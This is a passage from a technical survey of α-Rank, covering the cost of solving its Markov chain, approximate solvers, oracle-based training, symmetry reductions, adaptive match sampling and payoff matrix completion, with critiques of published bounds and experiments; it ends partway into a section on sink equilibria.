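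Simulation has an advantage in very large games. If the walk's position quickly becomes almost independent of where it started, 1,600 well-separated samples are enough to estimate a share of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.01, whether the game has 64 profiles or a trillion. But simulation can rank only the profiles that the walk visits often. The walk would almost never reach a profile with a share of one in a billion, and finding a single good profile among k^N others can take as long as trying them all.

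*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) points to exact algorithms that are much faster in theory, finding a chain's stationary distribution in time almost linear in the size of its graph. With 20 players and four strategies per player, such an algorithm would still have to read 67 trillion non-zero entries in the transition matrix.

### When the chain mixes slowly

A chain *mixes* slowly if the starting point affects its distribution for a long time. In Battle of the Sexes at m = 50 and α = 0.1, power iteration starting at (O, O) takes about 197,000 steps to close 63% of the gap between the shares of (O, O) and (M, M).

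Simulation is even slower here because it also has to average out random variation. It takes about a billion steps to estimate the share of (O, O) with a standard error of one percentage point.

The program can save steps by calculating the average time until the chain leaves a profile, adding it to the profile's counter, and jumping straight to the next profile. About 2,500 departures from the two sinks then give the same accuracy. But each visit requires the payoffs of all N(k − 1) possible switches, and this shortcut doesn't help much if a sink contains a cycle, because the walk keeps circling inside it.

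Adding players has a much smaller effect. At α = 0, where payoffs don't matter, the corresponding time is N(k − 1)m/k steps, which is 750 for 20 players with four strategies each and m = 50. Rankings are supposed to come from large values of α, but the delay between sinks grows with α, so the settings evaluators most want can be the hardest to solve.

Yang and colleagues missed this in their 2019 preprint. They bounded the number of power iterations using a lemma about the graph of possible switches, which does not depend on how likely each switch is. For Battle of the Sexes, the lemma implies that about three steps are enough, but at α = 0.1 the method needs 197,000. They therefore underestimated the power method's running time for games with several sinks.

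In the perturbed infinite-α variant with noise of ε = 0.01, the chain leaves (O, O) once in 100 steps, and the time to balance the two sinks falls from 197,000 steps to 100. A smaller ε leaves less probability outside the sinks but slows the chain.

One can also directly compute the limit as ε goes to zero instead of choosing a small value. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* calls this limit the *stochastically stable distribution*, and Hakim and colleagues cite a technique for finding it in chains where some transition probabilities vanish. This removes the wait but still requires the whole graph.

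### αᵅ-Rank: fitting π from sampled profiles

Yang and colleagues proposed a solver of their own along with their criticism. Their method, αᵅ-Rank, treats the search for π as an optimisation problem. It takes a list x of candidate shares and measures how far they are from balancing:

**(1/n) × sum over all profiles s of [(xC)(s) − x(s)]²**, where n = k^N

Here (xC)(s) is the share of profile s after one more step of the chain, so the sum is zero if another step would leave every share unchanged. The sum would also be zero if every share were zero, so the shares must add up to roughly one, and none may be negative.

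αᵅ-Rank enforces these conditions by adding *barrier* terms to the quantity it minimises:

**−λ log(δ² − (sum of x − 1)²) − (λ/n) × sum of log x(s)**

The first term goes to infinity as the total approaches 1 − δ or 1 + δ, and the second does so as any share approaches zero. Both push the candidate away from these limits. The weight λ shrinks during the run so that the barriers distort the answer less. At the end, the program divides each share by the total so that the shares add up to exactly one.

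At each step the program samples one profile at random, builds only the column of C for moves into it, and adjusts x to reduce the imbalance at that profile. The column has N(k − 1) + 1 non-zero entries, so the program never has to store the whole matrix.

The list x still has k^N entries, but they all start equal, so the program stores one default value plus a separate value for each profile that a sampled column has changed. The 2019 preprint uses this to derive memory and running time that grow only linearly with the number of players, for a given precision ε.

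The bound is misleading because ε measures imbalance, which can be tiny even when the shares are wrong. Suppose every profile has the same share, 1/k^N. No profile can gain or lose more than that in one step, so the total imbalance, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is at most 1/√(k^N). For 20 players with four strategies each, this is about one in a million. The algorithm starts with equal shares, so it achieves that precision before it uses any payoffs. To rule out equal shares, ε has to be smaller than 1/√(k^N). The number of steps in the bound grows as 1/ε², so it is then at least of order k^N, which is exponential in the number of players.

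The compressed list has a related limitation. In a game of this size, a million steps touch at most 61 million profiles, less than 0.01% of the total. All the others keep the default value, so they tie. Yang and colleagues dropped the claim of linear time in the final version of their paper.

Slow mixing also makes wrong answers hard to detect and correct. In the Battle of the Sexes with the first player's payoffs multiplied by ten, (M, M) should get 99% of the probability at m = 50 and α = 0.1. An even split between (O, O) and (M, M) is badly wrong, but it leaves each profile's flows balanced to within three parts in a million. Squaring the imbalances makes the error even harder to detect. Even with the original payoffs, ordinary gradient descent would need billions of steps to correct most of a wrong split, compared with 197,000 for power iteration.

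Yang and colleagues tested αᵅ-Rank on the original game, and it correctly ranked the two outings as tied. That test could not expose the problem because the algorithm starts with equal shares, so the outings were already tied.

### Adding strategies with a best-response oracle

For still larger games, the critics added a *best-response oracle*, a procedure that finds a player's best strategy against given strategies of the other players. The combined method, αᵅ-Oracle, starts with a random selection of each player's strategies and ranks the profiles of this smaller game. It then searches each player's full list of strategies for the best response to the other players' strategies in the top-ranked profile, and adds that response to the player's selection. It repeats the ranking and the search until it meets a stopping rule.

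If this adds only a few strategies, the program never has to consider most of the profiles. In the worst case, it adds them all and solves the original game. Yang and colleagues don't prove that it finds the right profile, and leave the question to future work.

The search can fail in a Stag Hunt. If the random selection gives both hunters only Stag, the top profile is (Stag, Stag). Each hunter's best response is the Stag strategy they already have, so the search adds nothing. But α-Rank on the full game ranks (Hare, Hare) first at m = 50 and α = 0.1, with about 18,000 times the share of (Stag, Stag).

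In a potential game, the oracle can get stuck only at a pure Nash equilibrium, because any improving switch would lead to a profile with higher potential. That equilibrium may not have the highest potential in the game. Finding the profile that does is NP-hard in general, so an oracle that always found it quickly would be very surprising.

### Testing αᵅ-Rank on drivers and magnets

On random matrices with 10,000 rows, Yang and colleagues found that αᵅ-Rank was about a thousand times faster than eigenvalue decomposition. The comparison favours their method, because decomposition finds thousands of eigenvectors when α-Rank needs only one. A sparse power method would have been a stronger baseline. They also stopped αᵅ-Rank when the gradient fell below 0.01, although most of their other tests used a threshold of 10⁻⁹. Because the matrices did not come from games, evaluators can learn little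 from the result about chains with several sinks.

Another test simulated five cars on a highway. Each car had five possible drivers, which makes 3,125 profiles. The "rational" driver had learned from the same rewards that the test used to score the cars, which penalized collisions. The four "dangerous" drivers had learned from altered rewards that encouraged collisions. Yang and colleagues therefore knew in advance that the best profile had five rational drivers, and both αᵅ-Rank and αᵅ-Oracle ranked it first.

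This is a useful check that the programs work, but the problem is easy. The design suggests that the rational driver earns more whatever the other cars do. If so, a program can find the right profile by letting each player in turn pick its best strategy, which means trying only 21 of the 3,125 profiles. The full transition matrix has only 65,625 non-zero entries, and the critics acknowledge that ordinary α-Rank can handle a game of this size.

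The largest test used the *Ising model*, a physics model of a magnet in which *spins* point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At low temperatures most spins point the same way, and at high temperatures this order breaks down. Yang and colleagues treated each of 25 spins on a five-by-five grid as a player with two strategies, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, profiles. They set α to one divided by the temperature and compared the top profile from αᵅ-Oracle with a standard physics simulation. In both, the order broke down at about the same temperature.

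The critics say that neither earlier methods nor αᵅ-Rank without the oracle could handle this game on their machine, which had 64 GB of memory. But each row of the matrix has only 26 non-zero entries, so the values take up about 7 GB, and power iteration would have fit in memory.

Solving for π was unnecessary because this is a potential game. Each spin's payoff is its own interaction with an external field plus half of its interaction with the other spins. The potential is the sum of the field terms plus half the interaction of every pair. With no external field, the potential equals minus half the energy, so α-Rank's top profile is a state of lowest energy. In an ordinary magnet, all 25 spins point the same way in such a state.

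The reported loss of order is puzzling because, in a potential game, the order of the profiles is the same for every positive α. An exact ranking would therefore have the same top profile at every temperature. If the top profile changes as the temperature rises, the cause must be the approximate solver or the oracle's search.

A sounder comparison would use the whole distribution. The probability of a state in the Ising model is proportional to e^(−energy/temperature). With no external field, α-Rank's π has the same form if α = 2/((m − 1) × temperature). Yang and colleagues used m = 40 and α = 1/temperature, so the exact π matches a magnet at about one-twentieth of the temperature they simulated. With the right α, a random walk on α-Rank's chain would be a standard way of simulating the magnet.

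### Using α-Rank to train agents

Muller and colleagues used α-Rank inside Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), where the strategies do not all exist at the start. Each player begins with one or more random strategies, and every round of training has three stages:

1. **Complete:** play matches at all the profiles that the latest strategies have created, and add the average payoffs to the table.
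2. **Solve:** compute a distribution over the current profiles. Earlier versions used a Nash equilibrium or an approximation to one, and this version uses α-Rank.
3. **Expand:** train at least one new strategy for each player against that distribution, and add it to the player's list.

PSRO thus avoids listing the profiles of every strategy that a player could learn, but it still lists every profile of the strategies found so far. Ten players with four strategies each produce 1,048,576 profiles. Muller and colleagues played 100 games per profile in their poker tests, and at that rate a table of this size would take about 100 million games. They also swept over α after each round, which means solving for π many times.

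The usual way to expand a list is to train a best response, which earns the highest average payoff against the current distribution. This works for Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, but Muller and colleagues show that it can miss the sink on which α-Rank would put all its probability. Their example is the five-strategy game in which X narrowly beats each of the others and is therefore the only sink. With the same numbers as before, the payoffs to the strategy in each row are:

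| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.01 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.01 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.01 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.01 |
| X | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Suppose training starts with C alone. The best response to C is D, which wins 10. α-Rank then puts all the probability on D, and the best response to D is A. Next, α-Rank puts all the probability on A, and the best response to A is B.

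Now the list contains A, B, C and D, which form cycles. At large α, their shares are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. (The paper gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which do not balance the flows, but the conclusion is the same.) Against this mixture, C earns an average of 38.70 because of its large win over B, while X earns 0.01. The best response is C, which is already on the list, so training stops without finding X.

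The best response maximises the size of the wins, but large-α α-Rank counts only their direction. Muller and colleagues therefore replace it with a *preference-based best response*. For a single population, it picks the strategy τ with the highest score:

**score of τ = sum of π(σ) over all current strategies σ that τ beats**

In the example, X scores 1, B and C score 0.4 each, A scores 0.3 and D scores 0.2. The oracle picks X, and the next round of α-Rank gives X all the probability. A strategy's score is proportional to how often the chain would move to it if it joined the list, so the oracle tends to pick strategies that α-Rank is likely to rank highly.

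With several populations, the score of a player's candidate strategy is the sum of the shares of all profiles where switching to it would raise that player's payoff. If the current game has several sinks, the oracle runs once for each, so one round can add several strategies per player.

### Guarantees and results

Muller and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games, training with the preference-based response always finds at least part of the sink. With several populations, training can stop before reaching the sink. In their three-player counterexample, the first player has to add a third strategy before the others can reach the sink, but the oracle returns one of that player's existing strategies because it scores higher, and training ends.

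This can be fixed by making the oracle return only strategies that are not yet on the list and have a positive score. Training then continues until the list contains every profile of at least one sink. That can take a lot of training, because a sink may include most of the game's profiles. For example, all nine profiles of the meta-game of agents A, B and C belong to one sink, so training has to add every strategy.

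The preference-based response is also harder to train because reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward, which is a different goal. A strategy that wins 51% of games against every opponent gets the top preference-based score of 1. Another that wins 90% against half of the opponents and 49% against the rest has a much higher average but scores only 0.5. The two goals coincide in symmetric games where each pairing always has the same winner, but they can differ in games with chance.

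Muller and colleagues compared the two oracles on randomly generated games with two to five players, where they could compute both exactly. The payoffs combined differences in overall strength with cycles, and the largest games had five players with 30 strategies each, or 24.3 million profiles. The preference-based oracle found more of the sinks at every size. In most runs, however, either more than 95% or fewer than 5% of the profiles in the final sinks belonged to a sink of the full game.

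The poker tests used the ordinary best response, so the guarantees do not apply to them. Muller and colleagues measured *NashConv*, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank reduced NashConv about as fast as an exact Nash solver. In three-player Leduc poker, where they considered an exact solver infeasible, α-Rank did better than both a uniform mixture of all strategies and an approximate method based on the replicator dynamics.

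These results are encouraging for α-Rank as a training tool, but each is an average of only two runs. NashConv also measures how close the agents came to a Nash equilibrium, not whether training found α-Rank's sinks.

Yang and colleagues tried a similar combination on simulated traffic, with two cars merging and three at a roundabout. α-Rank had a minor advantage over other versions of PSRO.

### What symmetry saves

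If the players are interchangeable, so that swapping any two of them just swaps their payoffs, the chain needs far fewer states. Omidshafiei and colleagues use symmetry to replace two populations with one, which changes the model. One can instead keep a separate population for every player and use symmetry to shrink the original chain without changing its scores.

Swapping two interchangeable players does not change the probability of any corresponding move. The chain therefore only has to record how many players use each strategy. If a players use strategy σ, the probability that one of them switches to τ in the next step is aηρ, where ρ is the fixation probability for that switch. The number of possible counts is the number of ways to divide N players among k strategies:

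**(N + k − 1)! / (N! (k − 1)!)**

If players are interchangeable, a state only needs to record how many players use each strategy. Ten players and four strategies then give 13!/(10! × 3!) = 286 states instead of 1,048,576 profiles. Each state has at most 12 possible switches, so the transition matrix has at most 3,718 non-zero entries, including the diagonal, instead of 32.5 million.

| Interchangeable players | Strategies | Profiles | States after the reduction |
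|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 286 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.1 trillion | 1,771 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 888,030 |
| 10 | 56 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 179 billion |

With a fixed number of strategies, the count grows only polynomially with the number of players. It is still very large when there are also many strategies, as in the last row.

The evaluator also needs to run far fewer matches. With ten interchangeable players and four strategies, matches for 286 line-ups provide all 880 different payoffs in the game. OpenSpiel's documentation describes support for compact tables of this kind, called heuristic payoff tables.

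To rank individual profiles, one has to divide each state's share by the number of profiles it covers. The state in which all ten players use A covers one profile, but a state with three players on A, three on B, two on C and two on D covers 25,200. Without the division, a mixed line-up could rank first just because it can be arranged in so many ways.

In many games the players' seats differ, as in poker, where players bet in order. An evaluator can make the players interchangeable by assigning seats at random before each match, but the results then no longer show which agent suits which seat. If a game has two roles, the reduction works within each role, so five buyers and five sellers with four strategies per player have 56 × 56 = 3,136 states. In the maximum-cut game every player can have different connections, so there may be no symmetry to use.

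Grouping similar strategies also shrinks the game. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) identifies styles of play in games that unfold over time and ranks combinations of them using the same kind of stationary distribution as α-Rank. If five players each have 20 policies that fall into four styles, the number of profiles drops from 3.2 million to 1,024. However, the ranking can't distinguish between policies of the same style, and the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of players.

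## Estimating the ranking from noisy or missing payoffs

Measuring the payoffs can take far longer than ranking the agents, because each entry in a payoff table is normally an average over games with random outcomes. A smaller chain or a faster solver does not shorten this step. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) gives roughly 40 minutes for a chess match and up to two hours for a full game of the video game Dota 2. The 56 AlphaZero snapshots form 1,540 pairings. At 40 minutes per match, playing 100 matches per pairing would take one machine almost 12 years, while solving the 56-state chain takes a fraction of a second.

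αᵅ-Rank does not address this cost. As Rashid and colleagues point out, it assumes that any payoff is cheap to look up and free of noise.

### How one wrong result changes the scores

At large α, only the direction of each payoff difference affects the ranking, so a measurement error matters if it reverses an arrow in the response graph. Rashid and colleagues include a test game with three strong agents and five weak ones. The strong agents always beat the weak ones and form a cycle among themselves, in which agent 2 beats agent 1, agent 1 beats agent 3, and agent 3 beats agent 2, each in 55% of games. Single-population α-Rank therefore gives each strong agent 1/3.

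If the measurements reverse any one of these three results, one agent seems to beat both of the others and gets the entire score. After 101 games between two of the strong agents, the weaker one has a 16% chance of being ahead. With 101 games for each of the three pairings, the evaluator gets the wrong scores about 40% of the time. With 1,001 games for each, this falls to about 0.2%.

Elo ratings are less sensitive to noise than α-Rank, because a small error in a win rate shifts them only slightly. Rowland and colleagues bound the number of games needed for both methods, and only the bound for α-Rank at infinite α depends on the smallest gap between the payoffs being compared.

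### A fixed number of games per profile

That bound relies on *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that the two differ by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

Take four players with four strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose that whenever one player switches strategy, that player's true payoff changes by at least 0.1. Two estimates are then in the right order if each is within 0.05 of its true value. The payoff table has 4 × 256 = 1,024 entries, so for 95% confidence in all of them at once, each may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/1,024. Setting 2e^(−2n × 0.05²) equal to this number gives

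n = ln(2 × 1,024/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,100

games per profile, or some 540,000 games for all 256 profiles. In general, with a smallest gap of Δ and an allowed failure probability of δ, the requirement is

**n = 2 ln(2N·k^N/δ)/Δ²**

| Players, with four strategies each | Smallest gap | Games per profile | Games in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 2,100 | 540,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 212,000 | 54 million |
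| 10 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 20 | 0.1 | 6,900 | 7.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Going from four players to twenty raises the number of games needed per profile only about threefold, because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of profiles. The total number of games still grows exponentially with the number of players, because games must be played for every profile.

For finite α, Rowland and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of games needed to bring every score within a chosen distance of its true value, but it is far too large to use. For two players with two strategies each, payoffs between 0 and 1, m = 50 and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ games per profile for every score to be within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The bound is this large because its proof uses a general theorem about how errors in a transition matrix affect its stationary distribution, which contributes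 a factor that grows faster than exponentially with the number of profiles. In their experiments, about 1,000 games per profile gave reasonably accurate scores for soccer and three-player poker. Smaller values of α needed fewer games, but only because the scores then depend less on the payoffs.

### Stopping early when a result is clear

A fixed plan plays as many games for an obvious comparison as for a close one, and it requires knowing the smallest gap in advance, which evaluators rarely do. Rowland and colleagues therefore proposed an adaptive method called ResponseGraphUCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"). It works as follows:

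1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's strategy.
2. Pick a profile from a pair that is still on the list, play one game there, and update the average payoffs and their confidence intervals.
3. Remove a pair once the two intervals for the switching player's payoff no longer overlap.
4. Stop when the list is empty, and run α-Rank on the estimated payoffs.

With suitable intervals, the whole response graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of games is at most of order (1/Δ²) × log(1/(δΔ)). This bound is worded as a total in the theorem, but according to the proof it applies to each profile. In the worst case, the method's only advantage over the fixed plan is therefore that it can be used without knowing Δ. It saves games when most gaps are wide, since resolving a gap of 0.1 takes about 25 times as many games as resolving a gap of 0.5.

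The guarantee excludes exact ties, because no adaptive method can be certain to settle a tie in finite time. Ties are not rare in practice. For example, if two weak agents lose every game to a strong one, their payoffs against it are equal and their confidence intervals will always overlap. A relaxed version of the method removes a pair when the overlap is small enough, but the guarantee no longer holds.

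The experiments drew random winners from known payoff tables so that the researchers could count the wrong arrows. They covered random two-player games, the ten soccer agents from the 2019 α-Rank paper, and Kuhn poker with three players and three strategies each. The relaxed version, using intervals designed for win-or-lose results, needed about a tenth as many games as the others and made few errors.

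Soccer was harder, with 100 profiles and 900 comparisons, and the versions without relaxation used the whole budget of 100,000 games. Requiring more confidence could even lead to more wrong arrows, because several versions kept playing the same pair until they had resolved it. A strict standard therefore used most of the budget on a few close comparisons and left too few games for the rest.

ResponseGraphUCB reduces the number of games per profile, but it still has to play at every profile at least once unless symmetry makes some of them redundant. In a small symmetric example, using the symmetry cut the total from 244 games to 20, all at a single profile. The tests had at most three players, with 27 profiles in the three-player case.

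### From uncertain payoffs to uncertain scores

An evaluator who runs out of budget still doesn't know the direction of some arrows. Suppose only the result between agents 1 and 2 is in doubt in the cycle of strong agents. All three agents score 1/3 if agent 2 is better, but if agent 1 is better, it scores 1 and the others score 0. A report that reflects this uncertainty would give agent 1 a range from 1/3 to 1, and the others a range from 0 to 1/3.

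With u uncertain arrows there are 2^u possible graphs, too many to check one by one when u is large. A profile's share of π equals one divided by the average time the chain takes to return to it, so Rowland and colleagues instead find the highest possible share by choosing the arrow directions that minimize this time, and the lowest by choosing those that maximize it.

This is a version of the shortest-path problem in which an arrow between two profiles must have the same direction from both ends. Constraints of this kind make such problems NP-hard in general. For α-Rank, however, dropping the constraint does not change the best value, because any inconsistent choice can be made consistent without lengthening the quickest return or shortening the slowest. Standard methods can then find the range in time polynomial in the number of profiles. The calculation requires the whole response graph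 but no extra games.

### Choosing the match that says most about the ranking

ResponseGraphUCB is designed to determine the direction of every arrow, including those that cannot affect the scores. In the game with three strong and five weak agents, the order among the weak agents doesn't matter because they all score zero. Rashid and colleagues instead choose each match by how much it is likely to reveal about the final ranking.

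The αIG algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible payoff tables. For each match it could play next, it simulates a result, updates the distribution, draws many payoff tables from it, and runs α-Rank on each. It measures the *entropy* of the resulting rankings, which is zero if they all agree and grows as they spread out. It averages this entropy over several simulated results for each match, then plays the match with the lowest average.

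This takes a lot of computation. A game with four agents has 16 payoffs to choose from, and the experiments used 10 imagined results for each payoff and 500 payoff tables for each result, so choosing one match takes 80,000 runs of α-Rank. That is worthwhile if α-Rank takes microseconds and a match takes two hours, but not if there are many players. Five players with four strategies each have 1,024 profiles, and Pieroth and Bichler needed 5.3 seconds to rank a game of that size. At that speed and with the same settings, choosing a single match would take about 314 days on one machine.

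A variant that needs less computation picks the match that should change the distribution over rankings the most, as measured by the *Wasserstein distance*. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Unlike entropy, it accounts for how different two rankings are.

The two theorems behind αIG apply to close variants of the algorithm, not to αIG itself. The first covers a variant that chooses matches by how much they reveal about the payoffs. After T matches, the probability this variant assigns to wrong rankings is at most about T × e^(−c(Δ²T)^(1/3)) for some constant c, and this bound goes to zero as T grows. The second covers a variant that plans all T matches in advance to learn as much as possible about the ranking. αIG looks only one match ahead, because planning further takes too much computation.

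In a test with two strong and two weak agents, αIG had little advantage over ResponseGraphUCB. With three strong and five weak agents, αIG did clearly better, and the gap widened when both methods could use prior knowledge, such as that two opponents' win rates add up to one. However, the weak agents in both games are exactly tied, and ResponseGraphUCB's guarantee excludes ties, so these games are close to a worst case for it. A fairer comparison would make the weak agents slightly unequal. αIG would still have an advantage, but ResponseGraphUCB could eventually stop sampling the pairs of weak agents, which don't affect the ranking.

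αIG mainly reduces the number of games spent on irrelevant payoffs. It could also skip some profiles entirely, but it still has to consider each of them before every match. All of its tests used two-player games with a single population and at most eight agents.

More recent work on choosing matches has moved away from α-Rank. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of ranking agents while collecting their scores on many separate tasks, but did not include α-Rank. Most of the 17 picked their samples at random. Two versions of Nash averaging, which is based on an equilibrium between agents and tasks, sampled adaptively but did badly, possibly because they concentrated on tasks whose results were unlike the overall ranking. The rule for choosing matches therefore has to suit the ranking that the evaluator wants, and sampling adaptively is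 not enough.

### Filling in payoffs without playing

An evaluator ranking a very large set of agents may have to leave some pairings unplayed. For two-player games, *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) estimates the ranking from the pairings that were played by assuming that agents with similar skills get similar results.

OptEval assumes that the payoff matrix has low *rank*. A matrix has rank r, in a sense unrelated to ranking the agents, if one can build all its rows by scaling and adding just r of them. The payoff matrix for a thousand agents has a million entries, but if its rank is 2, fewer than 4,000 numbers determine it. OptEval measures a random selection of pairings, finds a matrix of a chosen rank that fits them, and runs α-Rank on the completed matrix. One version takes exact payoffs and another takes averages over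 noisy games.

The main theoretical result is that about n × r × log n payoffs are enough for n agents and a payoff matrix of rank r, instead of all n². The number needed also depends on how much the matrix's independent patterns differ in strength and how evenly their information is spread over the entries.

The second requirement is essential. Suppose exactly one pair of strategies earns 1 and all other pairs earn 0. This matrix has rank 1, but an evaluator who measures a random 30% of the entries misses the nonzero entry 70% of the time, and then fills in every missing entry with 0.

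For noisy games, the theorem also requires a minimum number of games per measured pairing. The formula for this minimum includes the same kind of factor as the finite-α bound for complete tables. With ten agents, that factor is above 10²², so the theorem offers no practical guidance on how many games to play.

Many games don't have low rank at all. Du and colleagues list these ranks, among others:

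| Game | Agents | Rank of the payoff matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Disc game (a mathematical model of cycles) | 1,000 | 2 |
| Three-move parity game | 160 | 14 |
| Blotto | 1,001 | 50 |
| Kuhn poker | 64 | 64 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 880 | 880 |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft II program) | 888 | 888 |

Six of the twelve listed games have full rank, so n × r × log n exceeds n² and the theorem guarantees no saving. The method still used 60–80% fewer payoffs in these games and gave rankings comparable to those from the full matrix. For AlphaStar, it used a rank-32 approximation. These tests used exact payoffs, so they do not show how well the method works with noisy payoffs in the same games.

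An approximation that is accurate on average can still reverse close results, such as the narrow wins that give X the entire score in the five-strategy game. An error of 0.02 in X's payoffs would be enough to reverse those wins, although other payoffs are as large as 100.

The form of the data being completed also matters. In an earlier trial on the ten soccer agents, Rowland and colleagues generally got the smallest ranking errors by completing the log-odds of winning and then converting them back to win rates. Elo's model may explain why. Its log-odds are differences between ratings, so the log-odds matrix has rank 2 at most. The win rates are a nonlinear function of those differences and have a higher rank, which Du and colleagues put at 38 for a game of this type with 1,000 agents.

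Matrix completion is the only one of these methods designed to reduce the number of profiles the evaluator visits, which grows exponentially with the number of players. But it has been developed only for two players, where the number of profiles is just the square of the number of agents.

*Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) uses a related idea that applies to more players, modeling each player's payoff as a sum of effects from single players, pairs and larger groups. It uses logged games to determine how large the groups need to be. With 20 players who have two strategies each, the full table has about 21 million payoffs, but if only single players and pairs matter, 420 numbers describe the whole table. The experiments covered only three players with two strategies each, which gives 24 payoffs, and the results were evaluated with a different solution concept from α-Rank's.

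Even with a perfect model of this kind, we would still have to compute the ranking. In the maximum-cut game, payoffs depend only on pairs of players, but finding α-Rank's top profile is still NP-hard.

### When the payoffs themselves are uncertain

Playing more games reduces measurement noise, but not uncertainty about how much a person values an outcome. Pieroth and Bichler designed α-Rank-Collections to handle the latter. The analyst specifies a probability distribution over possible payoffs, runs α-Rank on each possible game, and averages the resulting distributions π.

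In one version of Hawk-Dove, each player is independently one of two types. With probability p, a player always does better by fighting. Otherwise, the player would rather yield than fight an opponent who fights. If both players are the first type, α-Rank puts all its mass on the profile where both fight. If only one is, all the mass goes to the profile where that player fights and the other yields. If neither is, the two profiles with one fighter get half each. Averaged over the types, the profile where both fight gets p², and each profile with one fighter gets (1 − p²)/2. At p = 0.98, the profiles in which one player yields still get almost 4% in total.

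Averaging can hide the possible rankings. If the doubtful result in the cycle of strong agents is equally likely to go either way, the average scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, although neither possible game has these scores. For measurement noise, the ranges that Rowland and colleagues compute are more informative than an average.

The larger test has five players, more than any test of adaptive sampling or matrix completion. The players are students applying for four places: two at a Gold school, one at Silver and one at Bronze. Each student submits one of six possible orderings of the schools, which makes 7,776 profiles. The schools prefer three "top" students to the other two. Schools fill places permanently in each round, so a student rejected by their first choice may find their second choice already full.

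Suppose all students value Gold at 100, Silver at 70 and Bronze at 25. A top student who competes with the other two for Gold gets it with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends up at Bronze, for an average payoff of 75. That is better than the 70 from a safe place at Silver, and α-Rank puts about 97% of its distribution on four equilibria in which the top students list Gold first. Those equilibria disappear if Silver is worth more than 75.

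Pieroth and Bichler then let each student's values vary around these numbers, with standard deviations of 6, 3 and 2. The share of the four equilibria in the averaged distribution fell to about 60%, because each top student has a 16% chance of preferring the safe place at Silver, which leaves a 59% chance that none of the three does.

α-Rank-Collections reduces neither the number of games nor the number of profiles, and it multiplies the computation. Ranking the 7,776 profiles once took almost 400 seconds, and the average used 1,000 sets of values. At that speed, the rankings would take more than four and a half days on one machine, although several machines could share the work.

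## What the sinks of the response graph predict, and the cost of finding them

Playing more games and using better solvers only makes α-Rank's description of its imagined populations more accurate. Omidshafiei and colleagues also offer the ranking as a guide to where learning agents end up. At large α, only the sink components of the response graph keep any score, so for the ranking to be such a guide, the sinks have to match the long-run behaviour of the replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning. Theorists have since proved that they match in some games but not in others.

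### From sink equilibria to attractors

Sinks entered game theory as a way to measure the harm done by selfish behaviour. The usual measure, the price of anarchy, compares a game's worst Nash equilibrium with the best possible outcome. In 2005 Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta replaced the Nash equilibrium with a *sink equilibrium*, because players who keep choosing best responses may never reach a Nash equilibrium. If players choose best responses in random order, they always end up in a sink. According to Hakim and colleagues, the 2005 paper defined a sink's value as the average welfare on a random walk inside it.

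Working from the mathematics of learning, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2016 to replace Nash equilibria with Conley's chain recurrent sets. By 2019 they were suggesting the sinks of the response graph as a computable substitute for those sets. The α-Rank paper, which both co-wrote, proved that every asymptotically stable sink chain component contains at least one Markov-Conley chain, and that each of these chains lies in exactly one chain component.

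The theorem left open whether any such component exists and how much else it might contain. Biggar and Shames proved in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* that sink chain components always exist, but did not prove that they are always asymptotically stable. They also proved that each one contains the whole *content* of a sink, which is the set of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to profiles in that sink.

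They then made two conjectures about *attractors*, the smallest sets that draw in all play starting nearby. The weaker was that every attractor contains exactly one sink and every sink lies in an attractor. The stronger was that the attractors are exactly the contents of the sinks. If so, the directions of the arrows would determine the attractors, regardless of the sizes of the payoffs.

### Games in which the sinks are right

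The stronger conjecture holds whenever each sink is a *subgame*, meaning all the strategy profiles that can be formed from some subset of each player's strategies. The simplest such sink is a pure equilibrium without ties. Every sink is a subgame in potential games without ties, and in two-player games without ties where one player has only two strategies.

Biggar and Shames also proved the stronger conjecture for two-player zero-sum games in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023). These games have a single sink, and its content is the only attractor. This result supports using α-Rank on win rates between two agents, as in the 2019 Go and chess tests.

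But a correct prediction can still exclude nothing. In the meta-game of agents A, B and C, all nine profiles belong to the sink, so its content is every possible mixture. This is common in small games. Among 3×3 zero-sum games without ties or dominated strategies, only two response graphs have a sink that leaves out any profile. In all the others, α-Rank's ranking comes entirely from how it divides the score among the sink's profiles, and the theorem does not cover that division.

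### Sinks that are too small

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved both conjectures. A small symmetric game shows how the stronger one fails. Two players each choose A, B or C, and the table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

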